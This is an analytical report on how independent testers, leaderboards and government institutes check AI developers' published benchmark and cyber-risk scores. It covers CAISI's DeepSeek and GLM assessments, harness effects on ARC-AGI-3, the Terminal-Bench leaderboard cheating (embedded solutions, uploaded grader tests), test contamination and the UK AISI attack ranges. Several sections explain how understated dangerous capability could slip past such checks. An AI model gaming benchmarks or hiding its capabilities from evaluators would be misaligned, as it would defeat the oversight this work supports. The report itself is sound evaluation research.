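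Brand also objects to the harness. CAISI ran the models in a simple loop with a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside products such as Claude Code. He argues that results from simple set-ups like CAISI's suggest that models cannot port an application to another language, even though the software project Bun had just moved from Zig to Rust, with a million changed lines. He would test each model in the harness that suits it best. His co-author Nathan Lambert agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but thinks the closed American models are further ahead than Brand believes.

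Other estimates of the gap are mostly smaller than CAISI's. Epoch AI's index, as Brand reads it, has shown open models three to seven months behind since early 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, states that the model's reasoning trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek therefore did not claim a two-month gap, and its stated estimate is much closer to CAISI's than its benchmark table is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* read the report as conceding a gap of about half a year, while the newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap felt larger than DeepSeek admitted.

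CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but has its own stake in the results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that its results show a widening gap between the US and China, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index shows a steady one. When NIST, which houses CAISI, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models, it quoted the Secretary of Commerce as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". A tester that commits to a benchmark suite in advance can't drop inconvenient results, but it can still choose a suite that is likely to favour one side.

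CAISI acknowledges some of Brand's points on its page. It marks the cyber score as an estimate, notes the different ARC-AGI-2 scoring, and says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' because of its prompts, harness and token budgets. It does not mention the effect of the weighting. There is also a case for using the three disputed tests, because V4 and Opus 4.6 both score 90% or more on four of the other six, and tests with scores that high would show a small gap however large the real one was.

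### GLM-5.2

Two months later, CAISI published a similar comparison for GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, as Z.ai claimed, but it did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a difference of about three standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 12 points lower than Opus 4.8.

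As with DeepSeek, CAISI was able to reproduce the figures it tried to, on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics test. On its other mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without this prompt, so an outsider who did not know about it could easily have concluded that Z.ai exaggerates.

The risk-score check could not be run on GLM-5.2 using Z.ai's results alone, because Z.ai published none on cyber benchmarks. CAISI tested the model itself and judged it similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability. If anything, then, the model is slightly better at hacking than expected from its general ability.

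### Harness and computing budget

In both Chinese cases, the scores disagreed mainly because of the choice of tests. Scores on the same test can also differ because the testers used different harnesses, computing budgets or versions of the model, or because somebody published a false number.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the clearest example of a harness effect, because one tester ran it on the same tasks with two harnesses. The tasks came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that the model plays without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed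 to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
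| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The better harness was also cheaper at every level of reasoning effort. Scores on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, while scores on the Provider Adapter hardly changed. The gap between the harnesses therefore depends on reasoning effort, and a single correction factor would not work.

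OpenAI had argued against the generic harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness then deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing long conversations raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and cut its output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its own products do. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies and now publishes both scores. Both positions are reasonable, because users want to know what the product can do, while scores used in a regression must mean the same thing for every model.

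Mixing the two causes errors. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. That is still an enormous improvement, but an outsider who put 99.9% into a line fitted to Standard scores would expect far too high a risk score for Astra.

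Testers can get different scores from the same model outputs because they count the results differently. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) collected 37 cases in which two software packages produced different success rates, costs or running times from the same evidence. They also rescored unchanged published outputs under other rules.

| Benchmark | What changed in the scoring | Effect |
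|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | How the software extracts the answer | 0.6 points |
| GPQA | How the software extracts the answer | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web search) | Fixed rule or a language model as judge | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench (using tools for a customer) | Final state of the database or the sequence of actions | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Above-median result or gold medal needed for a pass | 20.9 points |

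On τ-bench, the rule change reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, but the pattern is likely to hold for newer ones. The more steps a task has, the more a tester must decide about what counts as an attempt and as a success. Nearly all tests of dangerous cyber capabilities use multi-step tasks, so close agreement on GPQA is a poor guide to how well two testers would agree on a risk score.

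Masters and colleagues also examined 50 widely used packages for testing and training. None showed how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped beside the headline score. Packages that leave out failed runs give higher scores than packages that count them as wrong answers, and readers usually cannot tell which method a package uses.

### Model version

The best-known dispute over a developer's score concerned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when most rivals solved about 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, gives two possible reasons. OpenAI had used a pre-release version of the model, and the number of problems in the test had changed between the two measurements. Either could explain the gap without anyone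 having lied, and Crouse does not establish how much each contributed.

In Epoch AI's results, the smaller o3-mini ranked above o3. An outsider who had used OpenAI's December figure to predict risk would therefore have ranked o3 far too high and overestimated its danger. The scores are now only of historical interest, since OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

Versions also differ in their safeguards, which matter more for risk scores. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it ran the capability tests on the three American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public versions have these safeguards on, so someone who repeated the cyber tests through an ordinary account could get lower scores.

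Settings that customers can't buy have a similar effect. TNW, drawing on an investigation by Fortune, reports that OpenAI's launch page for Astra first listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, and later at 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI does not offer commercially. Both scores may be accurate, but the second is about twice the first, and ExploitBench is the sort of test an outsider would base a risk score on.

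### False numbers

None of these comparisons establishes that a developer made up a score. The direct evidence suggests the opposite, since Epoch AI's eight pairs agree within their error and CAISI reproduced the DeepSeek and Z.ai figures that it tried to reproduce. This evidence comes almost entirely from public tests with short answers, where a false score would be easy to expose and so unwise to publish. There is hardly any such evidence for danger tests. One partial exception is RE-Bench, where METR's and Anthropic's scores differ but may not be comparable.

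Fortune's reporter compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score that OpenAI listed for a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the final hours before a launch and proposed that companies state what they changed. Some of the edits made Astra look worse, so deliberate deception is a less obvious explanation, but an outsider who copied the numbers at the wrong time would still have had wrong inputs.

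### Effects on the expected risk score

The earlier numerical example gives an idea of which of these differences are large enough to matter. In that example, each extra point of general score raises the expected risk score by 2 points. If the expected risk score falls by more than 3 points, the check misses a 15-point understatement, and if it rises by 12 points, an honest report from a typical model reaches the threshold for a flag. The table applies this slope to the differences above, although real slopes vary between benchmarks.

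| Difference between two measurements | Size in points | Shift in expected risk score if it is the only predictor | Shift if it is one of ten benchmarks in an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, largest excess over Epoch AI's score (Llama 4 Maverick) | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| FrontierMath, o3 before and after release | about 15 | 30 | 3 |
| τ-bench, two scoring rules | 16.9 | 33.8 | 3.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3, best Astra score on each harness | 37.2 | 74.4 | 7.4 |

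Differences like those on GPQA are harmless once the predictor includes several benchmarks. But a change of harness on an agentic test can hide the 15-point understatement even when that test is one of ten benchmarks. In an average of ten, the change could create a flag only if there were also errors on other benchmarks or the model already lay below the line.

The choice of tests is a more serious problem because it affects the whole predictor, and adding more benchmarks that the developer favours doesn't reduce the effect. For example, someone who relied on DeepSeek's published results would consider DeepSeek V4 Pro equal to Opus 4.6 and expect it to match Opus's 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI measured 32%, a residual of −14 points. If CAISI's overall ratings are the predictor instead, a straight line between GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 gives an expected score of about 35%, and the residual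 is only −3 points. This second residual is somewhat too small because CTF-Archive-Diamond is itself part of the rating, and two comparison models are too few for a real check. Still, most of V4 Pro's apparent shortfall in cyber ability disappears when CAISI's ratings replace DeepSeek's results as the predictor.

Most of the developers' choices described here raise the general score, which causes needless flags but doesn't hide understated risk. Independent tests are more likely to miss an understatement. A tester who uses a generic harness may get a general score that is too low, which lowers the expected risk score. If the tester uses the same harness for every model in the fit, a loss that all models share cancels out. But the two ARC-AGI-3 experiments suggest that the loss varies between models, since the richer set-up added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and 37 for Astra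 on the semi-private ones. If a model loses more points than most with the generic harness, its expected risk score will be too low, and its developer could understate the risk by a corresponding amount without raising a flag.

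## Leaderboards and capability indices as a source of independent scores

An outsider who replaces a developer's general scores with independent ones needs them for every model in the fit, preferably from testers who test all models the same way. Leaderboards, public websites that rank models by benchmark score, are a possible source, but they seldom overlap enough to check one against another, and some publish results that the entrants produced themselves.

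### Who reports benchmark scores

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and recorded who had reported each result. The results covered 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and for 98.2% of these pairs, only one party had reported a score.

In most cases that party is not the developer. Developers are the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agentic benchmarks (multi-step tasks with tools), 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety figure probably doesn't extend to danger tests. Most of the collection comes from public leaderboards and the logs of common testing software, but many danger tests, such as Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, are private and so have no second reporter.

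Reuel and colleagues found only 180 pairs, or 0.4% of the total, with both a developer's score and an outside one to compare. Developers' reports of these scores gave neither of two basic settings, the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Third parties' reports gave 16.6% of these settings on average. Part of this gap may come from how the data was collected, since testing software logs such settings automatically, while a developer's announcement usually contains only the score.

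When several parties report scores, they often disagree. Different organisations had scored the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of them. Among the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter, the share was only 7.2%, apparently because most of those pairs have no two scores on the same metric. The 51.9% figure is the better guide for someone with two comparable scores, although the 5% threshold ignores sampling error and some of the differences will be noise.

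Some of the gaps between sources are large. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranges from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. For Meta's Llama 3.2 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported 20.9% and the non-profit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so part of the second gap may come from comparing different sizes.

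The collection is also incomplete. It lists only the developer's score for GPT-5 on FrontierMath, although Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself. So the true share of pairs with a single reporter is probably somewhat below 98.2%.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared database that most of these results come from. Each record has a field that labels the tester "first party" if it was the model's developer, "third party" if it was someone independent, and "self" if it was the person contributing the record. Another field shows whether the result was copied from a document or came from an actual run. Contributors fill in these fields themselves. When two scores conflict, the database keeps both. For example, the older model LLaMA 65B has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU, a difference caused by the harness.

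Scores labeled "third party" can still be wrong. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a well-known Stanford test suite, and compared their results with the official ones question by question. On one reasoning benchmark, the official outputs of a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. They could not compare results on another benchmark because the two runs had drawn different examples. Readers would often be unable to find such causes in the database, since 98% of its rows do not name the service through which the tester reached the model.

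### The sources behind Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most obvious independent predictor, because it already covers 264 models. Epoch AI lists the index's 59 benchmarks by the source of their scores.

| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 13 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified, Chess Puzzles |
| External leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, METR Time Horizons, Terminal-Bench 2.0, ExploitBench |
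| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, Cybench |

Nearly a quarter of the benchmarks rely on scores reported by developers. Most of these benchmarks are old and easy, and Epoch AI added them to cover a wider range of difficulty, which makes the estimates more precise. It acknowledges that developers may publish only favorable scores. To counter this, it includes its own runs and independent leaderboards, whose results appear whether or not they are favorable.

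The old tests hardly affect a strong new model's score on the index. Under the index's formula and its assumptions about noise, a score of 98% contains about 8% as much information about capability as a score of 50% on an otherwise identical benchmark. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, is the exception among the 14 tests because it is much newer and is a danger test. The index also includes a second danger test, ExploitBench, so an outsider who wants to check a cyber score should refit the index without either.

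The 32 external leaderboards differ in who does the testing, and Epoch AI relies on their owners to verify the results. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* explains that its scores for that benchmark come from the benchmark's own leaderboard. In the test, a model carries out tasks through a computer's command line, using a program called an agent. According to Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard*, written for the first version, entrants ran the test on their own machines and then contacted the team.

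Some agents on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard cheated. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that OpenBlock's OB-1 had encrypted solutions in its program file, QuantFlow's Pilot had uploaded the folder of tests that the grader uses, and ForgeCode had downloaded solutions from the internet. QuantFlow called its upload an accident. Terminal-Bench removed OB-1 and Pilot and changed the scores of ForgeCode's affected trials to zero. It now requires a full log of every successful trial and has an AI judge read the logs.

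These entrants seem to have made agents rather than models. Their scores could still have affected a model's place in the index, because Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort. If it does the same across agents, one dishonest entry can raise a model's score. Taking the maximum also inflates honest scores a little. If a model has four equally good settings and each measurement has a spread of 2 points, the highest of the four will be about 2 points too high on average. This does little harm when every model has the same number of settings, but a model tested in many settings has an advantage over one tested once.

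Terminal-Bench's staff ran and verified at least some of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 results themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.7% with Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, and 66.1% with Terminal-Bench's own agent, each with a margin of about ±2.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The leaderboard for XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, a test of operating a desktop computer, separates the two kinds of result. One page lists official results that the lab's team measured under uniform conditions, and self-reported results are listed elsewhere. The index also includes OSWorld's harder successor, and Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* names the public leaderboard as its source for that test.

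A cautious outsider could build a predictor from only the 13 benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself, but it would have few useful scores for the most capable models. Two of the 13 are old versions of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI drops for any model that has a score on the new version. The top models also score at or near the ceiling on GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and the mathematics contest OTIS Mock AIME. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra is at or near the ceiling on the hardest tier of FrontierMath too, and so presumably on the easier tiers. That leaves about six benchmarks, not many more than the four scores that the index requires for every model, so an outsider needs the external leaderboards most for the strongest models.

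The index also changes over time. An earlier version had 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that a model's score can shift when Epoch adds data about other models. An outsider should save the version used for a check, because a later version might push a residual near the threshold across it without any new information about the model.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic built its own capability index from Epoch AI's published code, but with very different data. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic uses it to see whether its models are improving faster than before, which helps it judge whether AI is speeding up AI research.

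This index may well be more precise than the public one for comparing two Anthropic models, such as Opus 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic has run both on far more tests. It is much weaker for comparing models from different companies. Anthropic acknowledges that only a few shared models and tests link its internal scores to those of other developers' models. The check requires many models from several companies on one scale, so those few links would determine how Anthropic's models compare with the rest.

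Anthropic describes the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could emphasize or downplay Mythos Preview's strengths. It used only the benchmarks it regularly tracks and admitted that this "itself has a selection effect". To calculate the margin of error, it refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This procedure can show whether a few benchmarks dominate the result, but not whether the whole collection is skewed, because every refit uses tests that Anthropic chose.

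### Five questions about independence

Knowing who ran a test is not enough to tell whether a score is independent. A developer can influence the result at five points.

- **Who chose the test?** With accurate scores on favourable tests, a model can look much stronger than it is, as the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro showed.
- **Who ran it?** The person running the test decides on the harness, the token budget and how to count failed attempts.
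- **Who supplied the model?** A developer may hand over a version that differs from the one it sells or the one behind its risk score.
- **Who paid?** A tester who depends on a developer's money has a reason to avoid offending it.
- **Who decided whether to publish?** If a developer can hold back unwelcome results, the published ones are no longer typical.

Epoch AI does well on most of these criteria when it tests a model that is already on sale. It picks the benchmark, runs it, and publishes the result with its code and usually the model's answers. Philanthropic grants and donations fund most of this work, and some projects have dedicated grants or commissions. However, Google DeepMind funded the paper behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, and members of DeepMind's safety team co-wrote it. Epoch AI describes the index itself as an independent product to which it holds all the rights.

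METR and ARC Prize, both non-profits, design and run their own tests. Their independence is most open to question when they test before release, because only the developer can supply an unreleased model, and it decides which version the tester gets and for how long. Anthropic gave METR and Epoch AI access to Mythos Preview before its release and says it used their findings in its own risk assessment. Testers may still do honest work in these cases, but outsiders have reason to ask whether they were free to publish.

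Artificial Analysis and Arena are companies, so an outsider has more reason to ask where their income comes from. Artificial Analysis combines about 15 benchmarks into an index. Arena has no fixed questions. Visitors type a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Developers cannot choose the questions, but they have been able to test private variants of a model on the site before a release. Arena ratings measure which answers people like, which may have little to do with whether a model can break into a network.

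### FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how one benchmark can be independent in some respects but not others. Epoch AI created it and presented it as an independent measure of mathematical ability. Critics later objected to OpenAI's involvement, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of that involvement.

| Question | Answer for the original FrontierMath |
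|---|---|
| Who chose the test? | Epoch AI produced 300 problems, which OpenAI had commissioned and owns. OpenAI also contributed technical expertise. |
| Who ran it? | Epoch AI and OpenAI each ran it separately. |
| Who supplied the model? | OpenAI used a pre-release version of o3 for its own test. Epoch AI tested the released version four months later. |
| Who paid? | OpenAI paid for the 300 problems. The investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. |
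| Who decided whether to publish? | Epoch AI was free to publish results for any model, but needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. |

Epoch AI asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them and promised to disclose such funding in future.

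OpenAI's access to the solutions matters more for comparing companies. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions except for a set of 50, for which it was to receive only the problems. Epoch AI could not show the questions to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. These terms are not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but only OpenAI could have done so. Training on them would have inflated its models' general scores and so raised their expected risk scores. The inflated scores would also have lowered the fitted line for every company, giving rivals slightly more room to understate their risk.

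The 50 withheld solutions are a partial remedy. A model can't have memorised solutions that its developer has never seen, but the developer could still have had its own mathematicians work on the problems. If a model did much worse on those 50 problems than on the other 250, Epoch AI would have evidence that access to the solutions had raised the model's score.

The benchmark also had a fault unrelated to OpenAI's role. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the easier tiers of the first version and 40% in the hardest tier. It now rescales the old scores in the index, so a raw score of 40% on the easier tiers counts as about 70% (40 divided by 57, the percentage of problems without errors). Before that correction, the scores were much too low even though they were measured independently.

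### Arena ratings and benchmarks as predictors

An independent score helps only if it predicts the result in question. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared several predictors on 38 models from a leaderboard for open models. The comparison was meant for forecasting progress, but it also applies to checking developers.

The four predictors were the Arena rating, the computing power used in training, the release date, and the first principal component of the benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. For each predictor, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the older models and used it to predict the newer models' scores on six benchmarks. They left the benchmark being predicted out of the component, so that a model's score on it was not used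 to predict that same score.

The typical error was 6.8 percentage points for the component and 8.0 for the Arena rating. Both are close to the 6 points of scatter assumed in the earlier numerical example, so the same calculation can convert them into detection rates. The last two columns of the table assume that errors are normally distributed and that a score is flagged at two typical errors below zero.

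| Predictor | Typical error | Flag at | Chance of catching a 15-point understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark component | 6.8 points | −13.6 | 58% |
| Arena rating | 8.0 points | −16.0 | 45% |
| Training compute | 10.2 points | −20.4 | 30% |
| Release date | 14.6 points | −29.2 | 17% |

By this measure, the Arena rating is not much worse than the component and far better than the release date alone. But the six benchmarks tested ordinary skills such as mathematics and following instructions, and scores on tests of dangerous capabilities may scatter more. The models also date from before most developers trained models to reason at length, so the exact errors are mainly of historical interest.

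Pimpale and colleagues used Arena ratings to forecast programming and hacking ability, even though the benchmark-based component had been more accurate, because almost every leading model had a rating and many lacked benchmark scores. Ratings also have no upper limit, unlike benchmark scores. But a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models rated at the time, so an outsider would have to take all the ratings from the same date.

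For January 2026, the study forecast success rates of 55% on Cybench and 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent, and 66% and 87% with the best available agents. CAISI later measured 79% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, and says that its scores tend to be low, so the higher forecast was not far off. The gap between the simple-agent and best-agent forecasts reflects how much the agent affects the score. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the study's simple agent solved about 33% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the best public agent at the time solved 62.2%. An outsider who knows a model's general ability quite well, but not which agent it will use, can still be uncertain by tens of points about its score on an agentic test.

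### Leaked test questions

If a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, an independent tester gets the same inflated score as the developer. Epoch AI warns of this particularly for MATH Level 5. It makes visitors prove they are human before they can read its logs, so that automated programs do not copy the questions into training data.

Training on test material can greatly inflate a model's score. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a small, 13-billion-parameter Llama model achieved results comparable to GPT-4's on MMLU after training on material derived from the test. To detect such cases, the researchers generate new questions every six months from recent scientific preprints. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing ones, or pick the sentence that comes next. The researchers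 keep the questions secret until the test, then publish them and stop using them.

They then compare a model's score on an established public test with its score on a secret test in the same subject. For one such pair, their measure of overestimation is

2 × (public − secret) / (public + secret)

A model with 80% on the public test and 60% on the secret one gets a value of 2 × 20/140, or about 0.29. The secret test may be harder, so this value alone doesn't show that the model had seen the public test. It is stronger evidence if other models show a much smaller drop between the same two tests. Liang and colleagues caution that values from different sets of tests are not comparable.

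Such automatically generated questions seem to measure real differences between models. Model rankings on them correlated with Arena rankings at 0.61 to 0.76, depending on the type of question. When the researchers generated the questions 32 times from the same articles, one small model's scores had a standard deviation of less than 1 point. Still, ordering sentences is very different from the tasks on which developers compete, so a predictor built on these tests alone would probably be less accurate than one that included programming and mathematics.

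A leak, like anything else that inflates a model's general score, makes a flag more likely. It can help hide an understated risk score only if many other models have benefited from the leak and the suspected model has not.

### Delay, cost and restricted access

Independent scores are often published late, as Epoch AI's were for o3, because outsiders usually have to wait for a model's release. ARC Prize published its scores for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, but this normally requires early access from the developer. Outsiders never get access to some models. Epoch AI reports its own results only for models it can run itself, which excludes those a company uses only internally.

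Cost limits how often anyone can repeat a measurement. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the test runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they left out agentic tests, repeated runs and models that reason at length, all of which cost more. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $360,000. Epoch AI takes some results from external leaderboards, partly because those tests would be too expensive for it to run. A second independent measurement is therefore least likely for the agentic tests that most closely resemble cyberattacks.

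The version of a model on sale may not be the one whose danger matters most. For example, outsiders can buy Claude Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's safeguards. Safeguards can also lower benchmark scores, because an ordinary benchmark counts a refusal to answer a harmless question about biology or computer security as a wrong answer. If a model would score 90% on GPQA Diamond without safeguards, and they block 4% of the questions regardless of difficulty, its score falls to 86.4%. With the slope of 2 from the earlier example, the expected risk score then drops by about 7 points if GPQA is the only predictor, and by less than 1 point if it is one of ten.

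Some services pass a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a score for Claude Opus 5.5 under the label "max with fallback", which suggests that a second model answered some of the questions. Such a score would reflect what a customer gets, but it would partly measure the second model. If that model is weaker, the score understates the general capability of Opus 5.5, and the risk score expected from it is also too low. An outsider could correct for this if the leaderboard stated how many questions were blocked or passed on for each benchmark. Otherwise, it is safer to give more weight to benchmarks that safeguards are unlikely to affect, such as mathematics and abstract puzzles.

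## Government test results as independent evidence

Government institutes can avoid some of the access problems that limit leaderboards. Developers let them test models before release, sometimes in versions without safeguards, and the institutes build tests that developers have not seen. But the institutes publish only a small part of what they find.

An official general score can replace the developer's as the predictor, and an official danger score can be compared directly with the developer's. The UK institute mainly publishes danger scores, and its US counterpart has published both kinds for a few models. The EU's AI Office appears to have published neither.

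### The UK's network-attack test

The UK result that outsiders cite most comes from a cyber range called "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per run. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

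Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two Chinese models in the table come from a joint US and UK test in July.

| Model | Complete runs | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
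| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | chart only |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | chart only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | not given | 11 |

The April test took place before Anthropic gave the model to customers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also supplied the newer checkpoint to its partners, so the second result is closer to what people outside the company were using. Testing an early checkpoint can make the official score too low. If a developer then reports an equally low score of its own, the agreement between the two will wrongly reassure outsiders.

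AISI does not state in either post whether safeguards were active during the runs, or whether Anthropic and OpenAI had any say over publication. AISI describes its work with both companies as voluntary.

Results from only ten runs also depend heavily on chance. If a model finishes 3 of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. At these success rates, two equally good checkpoints would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence that it was stronger because the April version had never finished that range.

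This noise matters if an outsider uses the completion rate as the risk score. A rate of 30% from ten runs has a standard error of 14.5 points. Combined with the 6 points of ordinary scatter from the earlier example, that gives a total spread of nearly 16 points, so a model would be flagged only if its measured rate fell about 31 points below expectation. A model whose true rate was 15 points below expectation would be flagged only about 15% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 6 points would take about 58 runs. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85, so 58 would cost about $5,000, far less than ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra. In the meantime, the average number of steps is probably a better risk score, because it also uses information from failed runs.

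A low result on a range can also mislead. The April version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

### The UK's narrow tasks

AISI has many more results from its narrow cyber tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit one weakness in a self-contained system. To keep results comparable over time, AISI uses a simple agent and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates what recent models can do. This is reasonable for the regression because every model works under the same limit, but judging how dangerous a model is requires an estimate that doesn't understate its abilities.

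The tasks are also becoming too easy. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A model could hide a great deal of ability on such a test without its score looking odd, unless its developer had reported results from a harder test.

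AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) applied both kinds of test to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It presents the scores in charts, and the text mainly matches each model with an older American one.

| Model | Closest match on 70 narrow tasks | Position on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | level with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

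An outsider can estimate numbers from the charts, which adds reading error, or use the matches as a ranking. Both Chinese models look weaker on the range than on the narrow tasks. AISI gives the range less weight because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

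### What the UK institute leaves out

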